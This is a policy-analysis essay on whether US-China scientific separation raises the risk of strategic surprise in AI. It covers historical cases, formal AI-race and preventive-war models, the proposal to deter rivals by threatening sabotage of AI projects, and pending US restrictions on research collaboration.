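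The stories are also a biased sample, because people remember the separations that ended in a shock and forget the ones in which little happened. Suppose that 50 pairs of research communities separated in the 20th century and that three of the separations led to a strategic surprise, a risk of 6 percent. Someone who looked only at those three cases might conclude that separation nearly always leads to surprise. A fair test would also count the surprises between communities that stayed in close contact, but nobody seems to have made such a list.

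Uneventful separations are easy to find. American, British and Soviet physicists worked on controlled nuclear fusion in secret for most of the 1950s. When their governments released the results in 1958, it turned out that all three groups had tried many of the same ideas and none had a working reactor. Ten years later, Soviet physicists reported much better results from a machine called a tokamak, but their papers left many Western colleagues doubtful. A British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and within months confirmed the measurements, in 1969. American laboratories soon began building tokamaks.

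The Allies feared a German atomic bomb that never came. The Nazi government was not rushing to use fission research, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

The historical record is also biased in the other direction, because it omits surprises that stayed secret. Mathematicians at the British signals agency GCHQ invented public-key encryption in the early 1970s, and the public learned of this only in 1997. The secrecy gave Britain little, because American academics independently published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. But the case shows that a government can hide a mathematical advance for decades, so the record probably understates how often this happens in codebreaking.

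### How today's links differ

A new paper from Beijing can reach an American reader the day its authors post it, whereas some German journals took well over a year to reach Harvard in 1917. Noticing the paper is now harder than getting it. Iaria and colleagues write that the main difficulty in accessing research is now picking out the best work from millions of papers. The unread Soviet translations suggest that this problem predates the internet and that personal contacts help with it.

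In 1957, Americans could hear Sputnik's signal but could not examine the rocket that launched it. American engineers can now download and test Chinese open-weight models, so they are unlikely to misjudge published models for long.

The United States also has much closer commercial ties with China than it had with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, when US-Soviet trade included little advanced technology. Companies that want customers usually advertise what they can do, but unlike university physicists in 1939, they have commercial reasons to hide their methods.

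Two other differences make history less reassuring. Stealth aircraft took more than 20 years to get from a published theory to combat, while a new AI model or codebreaking method could be in use within days, so a rival would have much less time to respond. China is also far closer to the leading edge of research than the Soviet Union was in most fields. In this respect it is more like Germany in 1914, whose scientists had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. If the results from the boycott carry over, Americans would lose most in the subjects where the best work is Chinese.

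| Case | How separated? | What did one side miss? | Was the information available? | How long did the lead last? | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–1949 | Almost completely, after 1940 | The US missed how soon the Soviet bomb would come | Partly; analysts discounted the calcium shipments | US lead of about 4 years | Not against the Soviet Union |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Largely, with some scientific contact | The US missed how good Soviet rockets were | Yes; Soviet officials had announced the plan | 119 days | No |
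| Stealth aircraft, 1962–1991 | Soviet theory open, US work secret | The Soviet Union missed the military use of its own theory | The theory was; the US designs were not | More than 30 years | Useful in war, but no lasting power over the Soviet Union |
| Boycott of German science, 1914–1926 | Severely, then less each year | Both camps missed recent research | Yes, but often months late | No lasting lead; 5 months for chlorine gas | No |
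| Soviet mathematics, 1930s to about 1990 | Severely, for decades | Americans missed results in Soviet specialties | Often, but few Americans read them | Decades in some subjects | No |

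## Working out whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

In formal models of technology races, knowing how far a rival has got makes a country safer only under some conditions. People who warn about separation assume that it does make a country safer. In the best-known model, teams that know each other's strength can end up taking more risks with safety than teams that don't. Knowing a rival's progress also affects the danger of war, because a government will attack to stop a rival's breakthrough only if it sees the breakthrough coming, or thinks it does.

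### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses its level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

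score = c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The number μ determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 1, the most able team, taking every precaution, only ties with the least able team taking none. If μ is 2, the more able team wins the same matchup by one point.

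The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams with e = 1.

| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Both capabilities | 2/3 | 5/12 | 11/48 |

Teams that know nothing are in identical positions, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. If one team lowers s by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. Its expected loss is ε/2, because it causes more disasters in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(2e). With e = 1, teams choose full safety (s = 1) at μ = 2 and half safety (s = 0.5) at μ = 1.

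A team that knows only its own capability c chooses s = c/(1 + e), which is c/2 here. Strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages two thirds of μ, so the risk is 1 − μ/3 for any μ up to 2. (The formula that Armstrong and colleagues print for this case has a misprint, but the integral behind it gives the values in the table.)

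When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead. At e = 1 the weaker team has nothing to lose, so it would drop every precaution if that could win the race. The leader has to stay ahead of a rival that takes no precautions, so its safety can only be as high as its lead. At μ = 1 the lead averages 1/3, which leaves a risk of 2/3. At μ = 2 the lead averages 2/3, but any lead above 1 adds no safety because safety can't exceed 1, so average safety is 7/12 and the risk is 5/12.

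### Close races and lopsided ones

Public knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose, for example, that μ is 2 and the teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own capability, both know they are strong, and they choose safety levels of 0.9 and 0.85. The stronger team wins with a 10 percent risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader knows that its rival is only 0.1 behind, so it cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent.

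If the capabilities are instead 1.8 and 0.3, the stronger team still chooses 0.9 under private knowledge, because it can't rule out a strong rival. With public knowledge it sees its lead is 1.5, takes every precaution and removes the risk. So public knowledge makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. At e = 1 the two effects cancel out when μ is 1 or less, and the harm outweighs the benefit when μ is greater than 1.

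When the teams dislike each other less, public knowledge can become safer than private knowledge. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the same formulas give a risk of 5/9 with private knowledge and 5/12 with public knowledge. A weaker team that minds its rival's success less is less willing to take large risks to overtake it, so the leader can take more precautions even when its lead is small.

The top row of the table has little practical use, because no policy could keep a company from knowing its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to that level of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be, but companies now measure their progress constantly. Separation could at most move the United States and China from public knowledge toward private knowledge. When e = 1 and μ is 2 or less, that shift makes a modest difference or none. The number of competitors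 matters more, and several companies in each country are racing to build better AI. At μ = 2, having five teams instead of two raises the risk to about two thirds, whether capabilities are private or public.

### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Real research is less predictable, and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. Each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, as before, but performance now affects only the chance of winning:

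P(A wins) = exp(m × k_A) / (exp(m × k_A) + exp(m × k_B))

Economists call this a contest function. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, chance alone decides the race. As m grows, smaller leads are enough to decide it, and at infinite m the better performer always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

If one of two equally able states gives up a tenth of full safety, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 52 percent at m = 1, to 65 percent at m = 6 and to 99 percent at m = 50. Few governments would accept a higher risk of disaster to improve their chance of winning by two percentage points, but many might to improve it by 49.

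Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In the case they plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer when decisiveness (m) rises above about 6. At that level, a state that dropped all its precautions would beat an equally able and fully careful one more than 99 percent of the time.

The case for openness is stronger when luck plays a larger part in the race. Cutting corners then does little to improve a state's chances, so two states that know they are closely matched have less reason to do it. A state that knows it is far behind can still see that it has little chance of winning and stop taking risks. If each state knows only its own progress, a weak state keeps taking risks in case its rival is weak too.

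Openness does not always add much risk in a decisive race either. With the same values for μ and enmity, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49 percent in both conditions when the better performer always wins. The harm from public knowledge is clearest when enmity and μ are both high.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the "missile gap" of the late 1950s as an example of the harm from secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force believed them. The United States rushed to catch up, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The Soviet Union might have avoided this buildup by credibly revealing its real numbers.

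However, the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning it was ahead. Better information did not end the race, so the example fits the theory poorly after 1961, although it fits the earlier years.

### Which kind of race AI resembles

AI today looks like a fairly close race in which luck still matters a lot. Chinese models trail released American ones by only months, and companies on both sides can see this from public tests. Each government also treats the other's success as a threat, so enmity is probably high. If a small lead decided such a race, public knowledge of each side's progress would be dangerous.

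But a small lead does not yet seem to decide the race. OpenAI had money, chips and many of the best researchers, but seems to have spent two years failing to scale up pretraining. DeepSeek came close to the leading companies with far fewer chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when they are improving something that already exists. AI research involves both. Scaling up known methods brings fairly predictable gains, but some of the largest recent gains came from new kinds of training.

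Nobody has measured m for AI, so this is a judgment, which favors openness for now but could change. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a race usually becomes more decisive as the goal gets closer. Early in the work on the atomic bomb, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the US government was willing to spend enormous sums.

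In 2023, they cautioned against hype about language models and cited surveys of experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has made those forecasts less reassuring. The race would also become much more decisive if AI began to do most AI research. So mutual knowledge of exact capabilities could become more dangerous just as governments became most eager to have it.

AI companies also release risky systems before anyone has won, which makes the race more dangerous than it appears in the basic models. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's precautions matter too, both states take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

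### When disaster is worse than losing

At e = 1, Armstrong and colleagues count a disaster and a rival's victory as equally bad, so a team that expects to lose gives up nothing by taking risks. Treating the two as equally bad is strange if the disaster could be human extinction, and newer models don't make that assumption.

The usual model of the race is a prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* also uses. In a typical version, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

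Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think these payoffs are wrong. They argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) raises the risk of several catastrophes, including war and loss of control over AI, which would also hurt the winner. They accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but argue that a country can influence whether its rival does.

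Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build this into a model of two states that either pause or race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. They set the value of winning at 1 and let the loss from disaster, C, exceed it. They assume racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

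In a simplified version, the two states are equally strong, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone wins 90 percent of the time. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.765 − 0.135C, which is better than 0.5 only if C is below about 2. If the rival races, racing too is worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing is worth 0.1 − 0.135C, so racing is better unless C is above about 22.

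| Cost of disaster | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Race | Race |
| Between 2 and 22 | Pause | Race |
| Above 22 | Pause | Pause |

In the middle range, each state wants to do what the other does. Both prefer a mutual pause, but each will pause only if it believes the other is pausing too. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of trust. When the states are unequal, a fourth outcome can occur, in which the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it.

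Visibility is clearly valuable in the middle range, but there a state needs to know how its rival is behaving, whereas in the two earlier models states learn how strong their rival is. A country might know that its rival is pausing without knowing how good the rival's best AI system is, and that could be the safest combination.

Roussel and colleagues also find that some uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible widens the range in which pausing is rational. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. These results depend on leaders believing the risks are large, because a government that puts C below 2 will race however much it knows about its rival's progress.

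The disasters in these race models are accidents or a loss of control, which become more likely when developers neglect safety. The models don't measure the danger of strategic surprise or war. They also treat capabilities as given, so a state in them that learns about its rival's progress can't copy it or prepare a defense. Someone could accept all their results and still want to see a rival's progress for other reasons.

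### How fear of a power shift can lead to attack

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) why states fight when a deal would spare both of them the losses of war. He found two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight: states have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they can't credibly promise to keep a deal.

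A coming shift in power creates the second problem. Suppose China believes that the United States will have overwhelmingly powerful AI in two years. The United States can promise not to exploit it, but nothing would hold the country to that promise once it had that AI. China might then prefer a preventive attack, using force or sabotage now to stop its rival from becoming stronger later. The same logic applies with the countries reversed.

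Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examine what uncertainty adds. In their model a rising state decides in secret whether to arm. Its rival detects the arming with probability p and then decides whether to attack. Attacking is worthwhile if the expected shift in power is larger than the cost of war. The rising state doesn't arm if

(1 − p) × shift in power ≤ cost of arming

because an attack would take away whatever it hoped to gain. So if the rival is likely enough to notice, the rising state doesn't arm and there is no war. If it isn't, the rising state sometimes arms, hoping to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, and sometimes attacks without evidence.

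The table uses made-up values for the shift (0.3), the cost of war (0.2) and the cost of arming (0.1), each as a share of what the two states are competing over.

| Chance of detecting the arming | Probability of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% | 11% |
| 60% | 58% | 5% |
| 67% or more | 0% | None |

The probabilities are high because the example combines a large shift with a war that does little damage, so the pattern matters more than their size. Better detection steadily reduces the share of attacks on states that were not arming. But it barely reduces the probability of war until detection is good enough to deter arming, at which point the danger disappears. If a similar threshold exists for AI, somewhat more exchange between scientists might do little to prevent an attack.

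Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, after which inspectors found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program. They dispute the political scientist David Lake's account of that war, but Lake called their paper an important addition in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva. In his summary, the danger depends on how cheap the war is, how uncertain the attacker is about the other side's program and how effective the attack would be.

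Unlike the rivals in that case, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them would be extremely costly. If the war in the example cost more than 0.3, the rival would never attack, no matter what it could see. The United States held back even when the cost was much lower. It seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but let China test its first bomb in 1964.

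AI also fits the model badly because Debs and Monteiro treat arming as an expense, whereas companies build AI because it makes money. If arming is profitable, the rising state goes ahead even when its rival is certain to see it. Visibility then no longer prevents the shift in power and only helps the rival decide when to attack.

Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Known Unknowns* assumes that both sides know how large the shift in power would be. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states must estimate future shifts from past and present strength. The paper finds that standard models predict too much war because they leave out this uncertainty. A government unsure whether a rival's new AI will matter has less reason to start a war over it.

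In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. They give several reasons to doubt that either side would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the program, and it is hard to imagine going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But they think an attack would be much likelier if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself at an accelerating rate. In that case, seeing the rival's progress clearly would increase the danger.

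*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that shape the risk of preventive attack and applies them to AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, the revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, suggests that the odds of an attack depend heavily on what leaders believe about the technology. Import AI warns that telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare, but could also convince them that they must stop a rival. Warnings about strategic surprise present the same problem, since they can make governments more careful or more frightened.

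Experts also disagree about which period is the most dangerous. In RAND's 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress could improve stability by ending the ambiguity before AGI arrives, while Miles Brundage argues that unrestrained competition risks disaster. Kreps's argument is weaker if AGI doesn't arrive as a single event that everyone can recognize, and the disputes over how to measure a capability gap suggest that it won't.

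### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Covert sabotage carries much less risk than war, so the nuclear objection applies to it less. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that states can use the threat of sabotage to keep each other from seeking dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

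They reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. States would therefore disable a project that came too close, and a state that expects this has little reason to start one. The attacks could escalate in steps:

1. Spies learn what the project is doing, for example by breaking into employees' phones.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly corrupt training data or model weights, so that the finished model disappoints.
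3. Hackers openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data center or its power plant.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the early steps would usually be enough. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim might not realize that someone had interfered. They also think defense is impractical. An underground data center could take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and its staff could still betray it.

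This kind of deterrence requires a state to know that a dangerous project exists, tell it apart from an ordinary commercial service and act before the project is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might do these inspections and report only whether a site follows the rules, without revealing its secrets. They also want states to put data centers far from cities, agree not to fortify them and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

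*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND paper, also examines the nuclear comparison. The comparison fails in an important way, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice, while deterrence by sabotage requires a state to strike first, based on a forecast. The example escalation ladder from Hendrycks and colleagues lists possible attacks, but not how much progress would justify each one. A state will attack harmless projects if it sets that threshold too low, and may attack too late if it sets it too high.

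Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites would easily detect a huge government project to build superintelligence. But satellites would miss an advance that came from further training of an existing model, as GLM-5.3's hacking skills did.

Sabotage might also fail. A company can keep copies of its model and restart a spoiled training run, and its researchers would still know the method. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. If they didn't, the attacker would have to accept the rival's lead or resort to missiles. A state that expected sabotage would also have good reason to hide its work and spread it over many sites, which would make mistaken attacks more likely.

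*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. That may well be better policy, but recommending it does not show that sabotage won't happen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that if sabotage is easy enough, threats of it could become the default without any agreement. Countries might then restrain themselves to avoid provoking an attack, or they might carry out sabotage and escalate.

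Mutual sabotage would probably also push the two research communities further apart. Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to use well-placed or coerced insiders, and they note that a large share of the researchers in an American superintelligence project would have to be Chinese nationals. A government that feared sabotage would be tempted to exclude them, and to treat visiting scientists and joint projects as possible cover for an attack. If it did, it would lose much of the informal contact through which it might learn whether a rival's project was dangerous.

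A country can also lower the danger by needing less information about its rival. If it can absorb a surprise, it has less reason to attack on a guess about the rival's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defenses against fast-changing military uses of AI, whatever path the technology takes. In the lead-time test, these steps shorten the time needed to offset a rival's advance.

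## Choosing between restriction, monitoring and renewed exchange

Governments that fear a technological surprise can try to slow a rival's research, learn more about it, or limit the harm it could do. These aims often conflict. Ending joint projects may slow Chinese research, for example, but it also ends one of the ways Americans learn about that research.

| Option | How it should help | Main cost | Sign of failure |
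|---|---|---|---|
| Broad restriction | China makes fewer advances and takes longer to match American ones | Americans see less of Chinese research and may do less of their own | China advances as fast as before, and Americans hear of it later |
| Narrow restriction | The same, in a few fields | Officials must keep deciding where the lines run | The list of closed fields keeps growing |
| Exchange with safeguards | China finds it harder to hide an advance | Some know-how reaches China | Americans share results and get little back |
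| Monitoring | Americans notice advances sooner | Skilled analysts, and computers for tests | An advance in the public record still shocks officials |
| Government talks | Neither side mistakes an accident for an attack | False reassurance | Nobody answers in a crisis |
| Defenses | A lead brings its owner less power | Money and years of work | Important systems stay unprotected |

Exchange and monitoring act on the middle of the four-step chain, where work stays hidden and a rival takes time to notice it. Talks and defenses mostly limit what a leader can do with its lead. Restriction instead cuts ties in the hope that China will have fewer advances to hide and American leads will last longer.

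### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction, like supporters of exchange, stress that people who work together learn things that aren't in published papers. A joint project that teaches Americans about unpublished Chinese work also teaches the Chinese partners about unpublished American work. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to bring civilian technology into the armed forces, so a method from a university laboratory can end up in a weapon even if the scientists never intended it.

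John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is the best-known advocate of restriction. In the committee's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer-Funded Research from China* (2026), he warns against joint work on "dual-use technologies that could one day be used against our country". Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses.

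Joint work can also benefit one side more than the other. Chinese partners usually have more to learn in fields where the United States leads, which probably include frontier AI, but the United States does not lead in every sensitive field. Steven Kivelson, a theoretical physicist at Stanford University, told China Daily that Chinese researchers lead the world in many aspects of making and probing quantum materials, and that losing direct contact with them would harm his own science.

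Slowing China would also lengthen any American lead. Some historical evidence supports this, since scientists who lost access to the best foreign work after 1914 became less productive. But a few extra months would matter only if the lead were already nearly long enough to bring lasting power. A longer lead might also give China more reason to consider sabotage.

The most detailed evidence of abuse comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). The committee released it with more than 700 pages of investigators' records from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US funder of basic research. The records describe scientists who hid Chinese appointments, pay from Chinese institutions or membership of Chinese recruitment programs, sometimes for years. This weakens the claim that universities can police themselves. The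 records are poorer evidence of military harm, because hiding a salary does not necessarily mean passing on useful secrets. Case files also cannot show how common either is.

### What two proposed measures would forbid

Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced the main bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, or SIRA Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in May 2026. The same month, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026) proposed a broader ban as part of a rewrite of the rules for federal grants. The proposal would also turn what is now formally guidance into regulation that binds every agency.

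| | SIRA Act | OMB rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone working under a federal research award | Recipients of federal grants and similar awards |
| Forbidden partners | Organizations on 14 named US lists, or on lists that officials add, and people associated with them | Foreign adversaries, "countries of particular concern" and some others, with their organizations |
| Forbidden uses of the money | Joint research, co-authored papers, shared data, exchanges of staff, joint supervision of students | Any collaboration, between two countries or many |
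| Exceptions | An agency head may grant one and must tell Congress within 30 days | A law expressly allows it, or a political appointee approves it |
| Status in early December 2026 | Before Congress; Moolenaar was still urging its passage in October | Blocked until December 11 |

The SIRA Act would go well beyond current law. The law firm Choate points out in *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026) that the bill's definition of collaboration includes routine academic activities. Much would also depend on who counts as "associated" with a listed organization, which the bill does not define. The word clearly covers a professor at a listed Chinese university, and it might also cover a doctoral student in Michigan who earned an undergraduate degree at one. The White House science office would have to settle this in guidance.

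Still, the bill is milder than its predecessor, the SAFE Research Act. Zhang (2025) reported that the earlier bill would have barred researchers from federal grants for five years after they ended a disqualifying foreign tie. Lawmakers dropped the plan after nearly 800 scholars objected, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress*.

The SIRA Act could also hinder monitoring. Its definition of collaboration includes "access to datasets, software, or research infrastructure". Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has been on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist since January 2025. A university laboratory that uses a federal grant to download a GLM model and test its hacking capabilities is probably not collaborating with Z.ai, but one that asks the company for early access might be. The bill restricts only award money, so government employees could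 still run such tests, but agencies often rely on outside researchers.

OMB's rule would reach further, because it covers projects with many partners. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports a warning from the advocacy group Stand Up for Science that one Chinese researcher in a large consortium could force federally funded Americans to leave it. Grants for American work at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could be at risk. Americans also still hear about Chinese research in places such as European laboratories, so the rule could cut off this indirect source of information as well as direct contact with Chinese researchers.

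Cole Donovan, who directs science policy at Stand Up for Science, told Zhang that the ban might extend to some American allies, since Washington has placed chip export restrictions on 17 European Union countries. OMB seems unlikely to want this, but the possibility shows how loosely the proposal defines its targets. *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) quotes wording that covers any "collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered country. According to Schwabe's *New Grant Regulations from OMB*, the ban applies to travel and overhead costs as well as research.

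A spending law that President Trump signed on September 2 bars OMB from finishing the rule through December 11. The law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Scientific groups have asked Congress to extend the block, as in AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026). Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up* reported on December 7 that Senator Collins and some House Democrats supported an extension, but that negotiators had not reached a deal. If the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule, which generally could not take effect for at least 30 days.

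Agencies are tightening their own policies. The Pentagon told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). In October, the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the resulting end of more than 80 collaborations. According to the committee, NSF is preparing a policy that would bar senior researchers on its awards from holding posts at restricted organizations, taking money from them or working with them on NSF projects.

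The December 8 text of the annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would write the Pentagon's research security program into law. It would also extend a limit on Pentagon money for basic research with certain academic institutions. American universities will therefore probably face tighter limits on work with China even if Congress rejects the SIRA Act and OMB abandons its rule.

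### Chinese research kept growing as ties weakened

Critics of restriction argue that it has not slowed China. According to Simon and Wagner, China produced 27 percent of the world's scientific articles in 2024, up from less than 1 percent in 1991. They cite a 2023 analysis in Nature that found China had overtaken the United States in contributions to the most cited 1 percent of papers. By then, joint work with Americans had been shrinking for several years.

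This evidence weakens the case for restriction but does not refute it. China was also raising its research spending, which reached 2.68 percent of GDP in 2024, and its output might have grown even faster with more American help. Totals for all of science would also hide a slowdown in a few military fields, and citation counts favor countries with many researchers, who tend to cite colleagues at home. Still, anyone who argues for cutting more ties because it slows China should be able to name a field where earlier cuts did so. The case for such an effect is stronger for chip controls than for limits on joint research.

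Restriction also harms Americans. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, warned that overly broad legislation "actually harms our ability to outinnovate China". Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes this remark and cites a study of American life scientists in which those the National Institutes of Health investigated over Chinese ties later produced significantly less than their peers.

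The newspaper concludes that broad separation is self-defeating and that turning academic exchange into rivalry betrays the scientific spirit. It says China "has always been open to international cooperation" but does not mention that Chinese authorities have discouraged AI leaders from traveling to the United States, or that a leading Chinese association stopped counting papers from a major AI conference when assessing scientists.

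### Narrow limits and smart openness

Bateman proposes a middle course. He would restrict technology where China "seems close to securing unique, strategically significant, and long-lasting advantages", mainly to buy time. Most of the effort would go into American research, supply chains and training, because Washington has much more influence over its own technology than over China's.

Bateman's test is demanding. Chinese AI models trail released American ones by months, so most of them don't come close to giving China a unique advantage. A secret Chinese method of codebreaking would be strategically significant and might last for years, but outsiders would have trouble learning that China was close to developing one. The test therefore works only if Americans can see Chinese progress fairly well, and broad restriction would make that harder. The test also fits the chip controls poorly,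 since their main purpose is to preserve an American advantage.

People who accept the test could still disagree about AI. Bateman wrote in 2022 that the military importance of AI might be overestimated. Eric Schmidt, who later helped propose deterrence by sabotage, disagreed in the foreword to the same paper.

Bateman also fears that Washington could start a separation it cannot control, as other governments cut ties first to protect themselves. The Chinese boycott of NeurIPS in 2026, which continued after the organizers apologized, looks like a small example.

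Simon and Wagner put more weight on contact. Their proposal for "smart openness" would build on the science agreement that the two governments renewed in 2024. They highlight the agreement's reciprocity requirement, its closer oversight of project data, and its binding way to settle disputes. Reciprocity could mean that an American team gets the same access to a Chinese laboratory that it gives Chinese researchers at home. Records of who used which data would make misuse easier to trace, and a dispute procedure would let partners complain without ending a project.

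These are sensible terms, and they address the complaint that only China benefits. But the agreement covers work between the two governments and excludes AI and quantum computing. If the framework were extended to universities and laboratories more widely, as Simon and Wagner want, it would be least tested in the fields where a surprise matters most. Much would also depend on whether Chinese partners were free to honor the terms, since a scientist in Beijing may have no power to open a laboratory that officials want closed.

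The partnership between American and Chinese earthquake agencies is a strong example of surviving cooperation. It has improved early warning and lets Americans see how China collects its data. But earthquake research also has a military use, because the same instruments help detect underground nuclear tests.

### Whether AI can be divided

AI is much harder to divide by topic. A method that trains a model with fewer chips works equally well for a hospital and an air force. Safety research has the same problem, because a developer who has a good test for whether a model can build cyberattacks can also use it to make the model better at building them.

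Dividing AI research by what is shared seems more practical than dividing it into military and civilian work. Two teams could discuss published mathematics and compare small experiments while keeping large models, private data and computing time to themselves. Officials can check access to a computer cluster much more easily than they can check whether an idea is "military". This still wouldn't stop tacit knowledge from spreading, so anyone who regards that as the main danger will prefer to end exchange across the whole field.

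### What monitoring would have caught

Monitoring requires no partner, so it gives away much less than a joint project. Monitoring methods differ in what they can detect, and past cases give some idea of how well each would work.

| Method | Known case | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reading papers | DeepSeek, December 2024 | The design, chips and training cost of V3, weeks before Washington took alarm |
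| Tracking purchases and shipments | The Soviet atomic bomb, 1946–1949 | Calcium shipments that pointed to large reactors; analysts saw them and explained them away |
| Testing released models | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hacking skills well below the best American models'; nothing before release |
| Working under a rival's limits | DeepSeek, 2024 | Possibly that about 2,000 restricted chips were enough for a strong model |

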